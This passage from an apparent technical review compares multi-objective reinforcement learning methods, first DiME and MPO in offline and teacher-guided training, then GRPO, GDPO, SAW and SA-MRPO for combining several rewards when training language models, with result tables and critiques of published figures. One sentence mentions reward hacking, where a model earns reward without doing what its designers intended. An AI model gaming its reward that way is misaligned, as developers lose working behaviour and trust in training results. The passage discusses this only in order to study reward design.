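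One comparison in the 2020 paper seems to mix the two versions of the running task. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report a hypervolume of 2.2 million for MPO with a single critic, compared with 26 and 69 million for the algorithms with separate critics. The last two figures match those from the tenfold-penalty test. But the action penalties they quote for the single-critic policies, up to 10,000, suggest that the 2.2 million comes from the original task, where the algorithms with separate critics reached 6.4 and 7.1 million. If so, separate critics improved the hypervolume about threefold, not by more than a factor of ten as the paper states.

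### Learning from recorded data

The DiME paper also applies its algorithm to problems with only one reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded transitions, so if the critic overestimates an action missing from the data, no new experience will correct the error. Most offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ that produced the data.

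Abdolmaleki and colleagues treat closeness to the data as a second objective. The first objective is the usual Q-function, and in place of a second Q-function they use the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi_b(a|s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\big)$. The improved distribution for this second objective is

$$q_2(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\eta_2}\log\frac{\pi_b(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\Big)$$

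At a temperature of $\eta_2=1$ the old policy cancels and $q_2$ is simply $\pi_b$. With a weight $\alpha$ on closeness, DiME's projection step becomes

$$\max_\theta\;(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a q_1(a|s)\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset. The first term is the ordinary MPO update. The second is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions.

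Linear scalarisation of the same two objectives, with a single temperature $\eta$, gives

$$q(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)^{\,1-\alpha/\eta}\;\pi_b(a|s)^{\,\alpha/\eta}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)}{\eta}\Big)$$

This generally requires the value of $\pi_b(a|s)$, which the dataset doesn't provide. The exception is $\eta=\alpha$. The old policy then disappears, $\pi_b$ has an exponent of 1, and the formula reduces to

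$$q(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_b(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The algorithm can now take the recorded actions as its samples and weight each by $\exp(Q/\beta)$. Using advantages instead of Q-values gives the policy loss of critic regularised regression (CRR) and AWAC, two established offline methods. Their single parameter $\beta$ sets both how much the data counts and how large a difference in Q-values must be to matter.

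Suppose 90 per cent of the recorded actions in some state are left and 10 per cent are right, and the Q-value of right is 2 higher than that of left. With $\alpha=0.5$, and so $\beta=1$, the target gives right a probability of 0.45. If the rewards were ten times larger, right would get nearly all the probability, even with the same data and $\alpha$. In DiME with $\alpha=0.5$, half the target comes from the data, so left keeps a probability of at least 0.45 at any reward scale.

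The losses also differ in which actions they can reinforce. CRR only reweights recorded actions, while DiME's first term scores actions sampled from the current policy. This lets DiME find better actions than any in the data, but it also exposes the policy to the critic's errors on unfamiliar actions. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that CRR's restriction may be deliberate, to avoid those errors.

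The experiments tested two versions of DiME, one with plain cloning and one that weights the cloning term by advantage. The weighted term is the CRR loss at a temperature of 1, so the second version is partly a combination of MPO with the baseline. The table gives scores for both versions, conditioned on the trade-off, on some of the 18 tasks. The first four rows are from the RL Unplugged benchmark and the last four are from D4RL.

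| Task | Cloning alone | Weighted sum | DiME, plain cloning | DiME, weighted cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger turn hard | 132 | 515 | 896 | 928 |
| Walker stand | 286 | 706 | 950 | 973 |
| Humanoid run | 390 | 635 | 614 | 665 |
| Manipulator insert peg | 261 | 410 | 389 | 458 |
| Antmaze large play | 0 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Antmaze large diverse | 0 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Kitchen complete | 2.18 | 3.09 | 2.99 | 2.63 |
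| Kitchen mixed | 2.32 | 2.46 | 2.58 | 2.08 |

On RL Unplugged, DiME with weighted cloning beat the weighted sum on all nine tasks, and DiME with plain cloning beat it on seven. On D4RL, DiME with plain cloning beat the weighted sum on three of the nine tasks, and DiME with weighted cloning beat it on one.

Data quality may explain much of this pattern. Cloning alone scored 0 on both large mazes, so a plain cloning term there pulls the policy towards actions that fail. Weighting by advantage removes much of that pull. Imitation already works fairly well on the three kitchen tasks, and plain cloning beat weighted cloning on all of them.

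Abdolmaleki and colleagues chose temperatures for each task by grid search and report each algorithm's score at its best trade-off for that task. This tuning could already adapt both methods to a task's reward scale, so the scores are weak evidence about scale invariance. The tuning also requires testing many policies in the environment, which may be impossible with only a dataset.

The DiME paper's weighted-sum baseline was not always strong either. Published CRR scores are higher than the baseline's on four of the nine RL Unplugged tasks, although the paper calls the baseline a strict improvement on published results. On one of the four, finger turn hard, CRR had scored 714. DiME's gain over that score is about 180 to 210 points, compared with 380 to 410 over the baseline. The comparison favours the published scores, because they come from the best checkpoint during training, whereas DiME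 and the baseline ran for a fixed million steps.

### Learning with a teacher

In kickstarting, the agent can interact with its environment and can also query the action probabilities of an existing policy, called the teacher. The second objective is again the log-ratio, now between the teacher and the current policy. For three humanoid tasks (standing, walking and running), the teacher was a standing policy whose training Abdolmaleki and colleagues had stopped midway, at a reward of about 400. For two manipulation tasks, the teacher was the best policy from DiME's offline experiments.

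With a fixed trade-off, DiME did best at a teacher weight of 0.25 on the humanoid tasks and 0.5 on the manipulation tasks. With the weighted sum, none of the fixed nonzero weights tested beat learning from scratch on the humanoid tasks. The paper attributes this to the two objectives' different scales and suggests a finer search between 0 and 0.25.

The size of the log-ratio makes this plausible. If the teacher and the humanoid's policy are Gaussians of equal width whose means lie one standard deviation apart in each of the 21 action dimensions, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 4.6 across the policy's actions. A single action probably changes the return by much less, because the task reward never exceeds 1 per step. The teacher's term could therefore dominate the sum even with a small weight.

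Instead of searching for a weight, the algorithm can learn it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues adjusted $\alpha$ by gradient descent on

$$J(\alpha) = \alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)] - c\big)$$

where $c$ is a target based on the return from imitating the teacher fully. While the expected return is below $c$, $\alpha$ rises and the policy stays close to the teacher. Once the return exceeds $c$, $\alpha$ falls and the policy pursues the task reward.

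With this rule, the weighted sum performed as well as DiME. Both learned much faster than an agent trained from scratch and ended above the level of full imitation on all five tasks, with three seeds each. Good results here therefore did not require separate distributions. The difficulty with the weighted sum was finding a suitable weight, and a return target solved it. The target is in units of reward, though, so changing the reward scale would require measuring the teacher's return again.

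### Later uses

*Policy composition in reinforcement learning via multi-objective policy optimization* (Mishra, Anand and colleagues, 2023) applied MO-MPO to similar problems. Each teacher policy is an extra objective with its own KL limit, while the task keeps a limit of 0.1. With ten seeds per setting, a standing teacher helped a humanoid learn to stand more quickly, and raising the teacher's KL limit sped up learning further. The gain was greatest when the task reward was sparse. When the humanoid had to walk, the same teacher helped early on but could later hold the policy back, because the teacher never moves forward.

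Mishra and colleagues also combined two teachers for a point moving in a square arena, one that steers it to the line $x=0$ and one that steers it to $y=0$. When the teachers had equal limits and the task had almost no influence, the policy learned to go to the point where the lines cross. Averaging distributions can therefore find an action that suits both teachers, even though averaging corresponds to "or" in Ortega's terms. In another experiment, the policy set the teachers' limits according to the state and did about as well as with hand-set limits. All these comparisons are with agents that had no teacher or had hand-set limits, so they cannot show whether a weighted sum would have worked as well.

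*Imitate and Repurpose* (2022) used MO-V-MPO to train robot controllers from motion-capture data, citing the algorithm's success with simulated humanoids. The paper reports the plain sum of the rewards because the algorithm's full objective is implicit. That sum tracks learning progress but can hide a poor balance between the objectives.

DiME's offline loss has been applied at the largest scale. In *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*, Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024) trained transformer-based policies on data from 132 control tasks, using what they describe as a simplified variant of MPO and DiME. Their loss weights the MPO term by $1-\alpha$ and the behavioural cloning term by $\alpha$, as above. A large $\alpha$ keeps an expensive training run close to imitation, and the engineer can lower it during fine-tuning.

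Springenberg and colleagues found that this method outperformed behavioural cloning on several benchmarks, and their largest model, with a billion parameters, could still control a robot 20 times a second. But they set the temperature by hand, so their loss uses DiME's averaging but is not scale-invariant.

The 2023 and 2024 papers each share four authors with the DiME paper. They show that people who know the algorithms well can apply them to new problems, which is weaker evidence than a replication by another group. Kim and colleagues, who are outside this group, tested LP3, MO-MPO's extension to constraints, but did not include scalarised MPO in their tests.

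## Standardising each reward when training language models

Developers also train language models on several rewards at once, for instance one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. The prompt is then the state, and the model's whole answer is the action. A common algorithm for this training is GRPO, which does not need a critic. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and every reward function scores all of them. With several rewards, GRPO usually adds the scores first and then standardises the sum:

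$$A^{(j)} = \frac{R^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}, \qquad R^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k^{(j)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for the $G$ answers to the same prompt. Every token (word or word fragment) in answer $j$ receives the advantage $A^{(j)}$, and a clipped update like PPO's makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

### The reward with the larger spread

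Let $s_k$ be the standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group, $z_k$ the reward after subtracting its mean and dividing by $s_k$, and $S$ the standard deviation of the weighted sum. The advantage is then

$$A^{(j)} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_k w_k\, s_k\, z_k^{(j)}$$

Like the single KL limit in scalarised MPO, dividing by $S$ changes the size of the update but not the balance between rewards, so each reward's influence is $w_k s_k$. With equal weights, a correctness reward with a spread of 1.5 has five times the influence of a format reward with a spread of 0.3.

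Rownak and colleagues wanted to keep these ratios because their lorry's costs were already on a meaningful common scale. Rewards for language models often have no such scale; for example, one may be a judge's mark out of 10 and another the share of software tests passed. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues adapted GRPO to several objectives to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers intended.

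### Standardising before adding

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order of the two operations. Their algorithm, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardises each reward within the group, adds the results with weights, and then normalises the total over the whole batch of prompts:

$$A^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k\, z_k^{(j)}, \qquad \hat A^{(j)} = \frac{A^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

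Multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves its $z_k$ unchanged, so GDPO's advantages are scale-invariant. The batch step divides all the advantages by the same number, which keeps them from growing as developers add rewards. Some training runs failed to converge without this step.

GDPO divides each reward by its spread, which resembles what MO-MPO's temperatures do when the KL limits are small. Unlike MO-MPO, GDPO doesn't set a KL limit on how far each reward can move the model. It also computes a new spread for every prompt, which is closer to using a separate temperature in each state than to sharing one across all states, as MO-MPO does.

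The smallest possible group has two answers. The table shows their advantages with two binary rewards and equal weights, before batch normalisation.

| Rewards of the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(Liu and colleagues get ±0.71 and ±1.41 where the table has ±1 and ±2, because they use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$.) GRPO gives the same advantage to an answer that is better on both rewards as to one that is better on only one, while GDPO gives the first answer twice the advantage of the second. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO loses information this way, and they count the distinct advantages each method can produce. GDPO can produce more, and the gap grows with the number of answers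 and rewards.

A larger count does not in itself make the advantages more accurate, and one of the paper's examples does not work as described. Suppose three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. Each answer totals 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give nonzero advantages. The advantages for each reward are nonzero, but they are exact opposites, so they cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights.

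GDPO makes a clearer difference when one reward is nearly the same for the whole group. Suppose 15 of 16 answers stay within a length limit and 7 of those 15 are correct, while the remaining answer is correct but too long.

| Answer | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | +1.13 | +1.26 |
| Short and wrong | −0.88 | −0.74 |
| Long and correct | −0.88 | −2.87 |

GRPO penalises the long correct answer as much as a short wrong one, while GDPO penalises it almost four times as much because it divides the length reward by its small spread, which magnifies the one violation. Whether that is desirable depends on how much the developer cares about length once nearly every answer is short enough.

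### GDPO's own tests

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. One was tool calling, in which a model must choose the right software function and fill in its inputs. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. They trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct models for 100 steps with four answers per question, and averaged the results over five training runs. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use, the model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. Its output had the correct format in 80.7 per cent of cases with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. For the model with 3 billion parameters, GDPO led by 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

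Liu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics with two binary rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They trained each model for 500 steps with 16 answers per problem. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, followed by the share of answers over the length limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
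| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

Across the three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO had fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. Its largest gain in accuracy over GRPO was 6.3 points, though the paper's text also gives this figure as 6.7. Both algorithms lowered AIME accuracy compared with the original models, which were free to write much longer answers.

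Because the two rewards had the same range, the difference must come from how their spreads changed during training, not from their units. With both algorithms, the models learned to satisfy the length limit within about 100 steps, and their correctness fell during that time. The length reward then varied little within most groups, and GDPO gave more weight to the remaining violations, which fits its lower rate of overlong answers. It is less obvious why accuracy also improved. On the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps while GDPO's kept rising, so part of the benefit may come from more stable training.

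For coding, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 problems. With rewards for passing tests and for keeping correct programs short, GDPO raised the pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 points over GRPO on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates differed by at most 0.7 points, but GDPO had fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs on all four benchmarks. The paper does not report repeated training runs for mathematics or coding.

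### Equal spreads but unequal difficulty

GDPO applies each weight to a standardised reward, so halving a weight halves that reward's influence relative to the others, but the model's behaviour may hardly change. Liu and colleagues lowered the length weight for the 7-billion-parameter model from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, keeping the correctness weight at 1. The share of overlong AIME answers under GDPO went from 0.2 per cent to 1.5 per cent and then 0.8 per cent. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference, raising the share to 3.9 per cent.

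Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty between the two objectives. Shortening an answer is much easier than solving a hard problem, so the model satisfies the length limit even when the weight on it is small. Standardising puts the two rewards on the same scale but doesn't change how hard each one is to earn.

They had more success when they changed the reward so that an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the original model's 55.4, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent and overlong answers from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent. Under this condition a short wrong answer earns nothing, whereas with two separate rewards it still earns the length reward, however the two are weighted.

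### Tests by other groups

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, tested the order of the two operations in isolation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with two rewards, without showing it the solutions. One reward measured how many of the model's sampled answers agreed with each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other, self-certainty, measured how confident the model was in each token, on a scale that depends on the model's vocabulary size.

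Two otherwise identical runs combined a self-certainty reward with an agreement reward. The first run standardised each reward before adding them, and the second standardised only their sum. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the first run's accuracy peaked at 73.0 per cent and was still 67.2 per cent after 280 steps. The second run's accuracy peaked at 69.4 per cent and fell to 46.5 per cent. In the second run, the gradient from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from agreement. Standardising each reward first brought the two gradients to a similar size.

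This is good evidence that a difference in spread can leave a reward with almost no effect in practice. How much this harms the model depends on which reward dominates. Self-certainty is a poor goal on its own. A model trained only on it soon wrote short, confident templates and ended at 0 per cent on GSM8K. Adding the rewards before standardising them might have done less damage if the more useful reward had varied more. Joarder and colleagues ran each version once and did not try lowering the weight on self-certainty by a factor of 10 or 20, which would have had a similar effect to standardising each reward separately. Their method relies on GDPO, which they did not invent.

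He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, compare GDPO and GRPO on tool calling, using the same two Qwen2.5-Instruct models and training data as Liu and colleagues but a later version of the leaderboard. GDPO scored higher than GRPO with 1.5 billion parameters, at 33.8 against 32.6 per cent, but lower with 3 billion, at 35.6 against 36.3. GDPO's advantage on this task is therefore smaller than Liu and colleagues found, and it appears only with the smaller model. On summaries of Reddit posts, which another language model marked out of 20, GDPO scored 18.8 and GRPO 18.2.

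The strongest result against GDPO comes from drug design. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to modify molecules so that some properties improve and the others stay close to their original values. They tried both algorithms with several ways of combining the properties, and counted a modified molecule as a success if it met the requirements for both groups of properties.

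| Combination of properties | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Non-linear combination | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| Non-linear combination of rescaled scores | 48.9% | 47.0% |

The model succeeded 33.7 per cent of the time before this training. With a plain average, both algorithms lowered that rate, and GDPO lowered it far more. An average lets a large gain on one property make up for an unacceptable loss on another, even when the properties are standardised.

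The non-linear combinations give more influence to the worst property. For GRPO, Gao and colleagues used the geometric mean, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.3 instead of 0.5. For GDPO they used a smooth minimum of the standardised advantages,

$$A^{(j)} = -\log \sum_k \exp\!\big(-z_k^{(j)}\big)$$

An answer with standardised advantages of +2 and −1 gets −1.05 from this formula, whereas a sum would give +1.

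The last step passed each property through an S-shaped function centred on its target, with a steepness set by the improvement that the benchmark requires. This raised the success rate by more than nine points for both algorithms. GDPO is already unaffected by linear changes of scale, so it can only have benefited from the function's curvature, which gives differences near the target more weight than differences far from it. Gao and colleagues supplied information about which differences matter that standardisation cannot recover from the scores.

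### Leaving out the division

Some researchers keep GRPO's subtraction of the mean but drop the division by the standard deviation. According to Liu and colleagues, the algorithm Dr. GRPO and the training of DeepSeek-V3.2 both do this to reduce a bias related to question difficulty. DeepSeek-V3.2's training combined rewards for correct outcomes, answer length and consistent use of one language.

In the two-answer example, leaving out the division also distinguishes an answer that is better on both rewards from one that is better on only one. But each reward keeps its original spread. When Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling with the smaller model, average accuracy was 29.3 per cent, slightly below ordinary GRPO, and none of the model's output had the correct format. This is probably because the correctness reward has a range six times as wide as that of the format reward. When all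 the answers in a group are equally correct, ordinary GRPO magnifies differences in format, but without the division those differences stay small.

However, dividing by a small spread magnifies noise, as a KL limit does for an objective whose value varies little between actions. This matters most when a reward comes from a learned model, whose scores contain small errors. The problem is milder for binary rewards, since two answers either score the same or differ by a full point.

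Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, dropped the division for this reason. Their method, Darling, multiplies a learned quality reward by a diversity reward instead of adding them, because the two have different scales. A classifier identifies which answers to a prompt mean the same thing, and an answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

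Multiplying quality and diversity scores also achieves scale invariance. If every quality score is multiplied by 20, so is every product, and the balance between quality and diversity stays the same. However, multiplication is sensitive to added constants. Adding 100 to every quality score would make the percentage differences in quality tiny compared with those in diversity. If the quality scores are negative, a diverse answer gets a lower product than a repetitive one of the same quality.

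Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with Darling and with GRPO, then measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Darling reached 55.2 per cent and GRPO 48.7 per cent. On a separate test of novelty, Darling produced an average of 5.5 distinct answers and GRPO 2.1. With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the win rates were 80.4 per cent for Darling and 73.3 per cent for GRPO. The GRPO baseline had no diversity reward and kept the division, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from dropping the division.

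The results of Liu and Li can both be right. Dropping the division by the standard deviation did harm when training added two rewards with very different ranges, whereas Darling first multiplied its two rewards together. Neither comparison tests a version of GDPO that equalises the scales of the rewards over the whole batch but keeps small differences within a group small.

### Rewards with little left to gain

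Standardisation also exaggerates small differences in a reward that the model has nearly mastered. In an example from He and colleagues, one such reward varies by only 0.05 around its mean, while the other reward still separates good answers from bad ones. GDPO turns the small variations into advantages of ±1.41, close to the other reward's 1.73, which makes two answers swap places in the ranking.

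Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW) weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean. If a share $p$ of answers earn a binary reward, its coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. If half the answers are correct and 95 per cent are short enough, the coefficients are 1 for correctness and 0.23 for length, so correctness gets about 81 per cent of the weight.

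The coefficient does not depend on the reward's scale, but SAW is scale-invariant only when combined with GDPO. The version for GRPO applies its weights to the raw rewards, so a reward that is 20 times larger still has 20 times the influence. The coefficient also depends on the reward's zero point, as He and colleagues acknowledge in general terms. For example, adding 10 to every score of a reward with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 lowers the coefficient from 0.40 to 0.13.

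SAW's gains on tool calling are small. With the smaller model, it added 1.0 point to GRPO's score and 0.2 to GDPO's. With the larger model, it added 0.1 and 1.0. On summaries, it added 0.6 marks out of 20 to GRPO's score and 0.3 to GDPO's. These scores are averages over four evaluations, not four training runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. But SAW lengthened each training step by less than 3 per cent, compared with 159 to 189 per cent for a method that sets the weights by comparing gradients.

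Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure directly how close a reward is to its maximum. Let $\bar r_k$ be its average over the batch, and let $r_k^{\min}$ and $r_k^{\max}$ be the lowest and highest possible values. Their algorithm, SA-MRPO, replaces GDPO's weights with

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1-u_k)^{\gamma}, \qquad u_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}$$

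With $\gamma=0$ this is GDPO, and larger values of $\gamma$ shift more weight to rewards that are far from their maximum. If correctness is at 0.5 and length at 0.95, a $\gamma$ of 0.75 gives correctness 5.6 times the weight of length.

The change can make training discourage an answer that it would otherwise encourage. For example, a short, wrong answer might have standardised advantages of +1.5 for length and −1 for correctness. GDPO adds these to get +0.5, which makes the answer more likely. At the same saturation levels, SA-MRPO gives it a negative total for any $\gamma$ above about 0.18.

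Wang and colleagues compared the two algorithms on Qwen2.5 models with rewards for correctness, length and, in some runs, format. SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per setting. The largest gain was on AIME, from 11.5 to 16.5 per cent. The share of answers over the length limit rose in 10 of the comparisons, though it never exceeded 1.7 per cent. In coding, SA-MRPO improved the pass rate on three of four benchmarks, by 0.6 to 2.3 points, and lowered it on the fourth.

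A further comparison used a distilled 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and two or three training runs per method. The accuracies are averages over four mathematics tests, with standard deviations across runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6 ± 1.0% | 487 |
| SAW with GDPO | 47.4 ± 1.7% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9 ± 2.1% | 856 |

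This supports SAW's central idea, and it comes from a competing group. SA-MRPO's lead over SAW is uncertain with so few runs. Both methods also produced answers about 75 per cent longer than GDPO's, so they chose a different trade-off between accuracy and length. GDPO appears in the comparison at only one weighting, and a lower fixed weight on length might have closed part of the gap. (GRPO scored 33.2 per cent, but its training included an extra format reward and a KL term, so that figure says little about the order of standardising and adding.)

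Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of an unreliable reward by setting the length reward to zero for a pseudo-random selection of answers while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Corrupting the reward for 10 per cent of answers lowered correctness by at most 0.4 points with any method. At 30 per cent, GDPO lost 5.9 points, more than half of its gain from training. SAW lost 2.3 and SA-MRPO 2.1 at a $\gamma$ of 0.75. DVAO, another reweighting method, which uses the variance of the rewards, lost 10.2 points and ended close to the untrained model. The corruption increases the variance of the length reward and lowers its average, so each of these adaptive methods can treat it as a sign that the model has more to learn. Each corrupted result comes from a single run, but the losses at 30 per cent are large enough to suggest that developers should check how reliable a reward is before giving it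 the same influence as the others.
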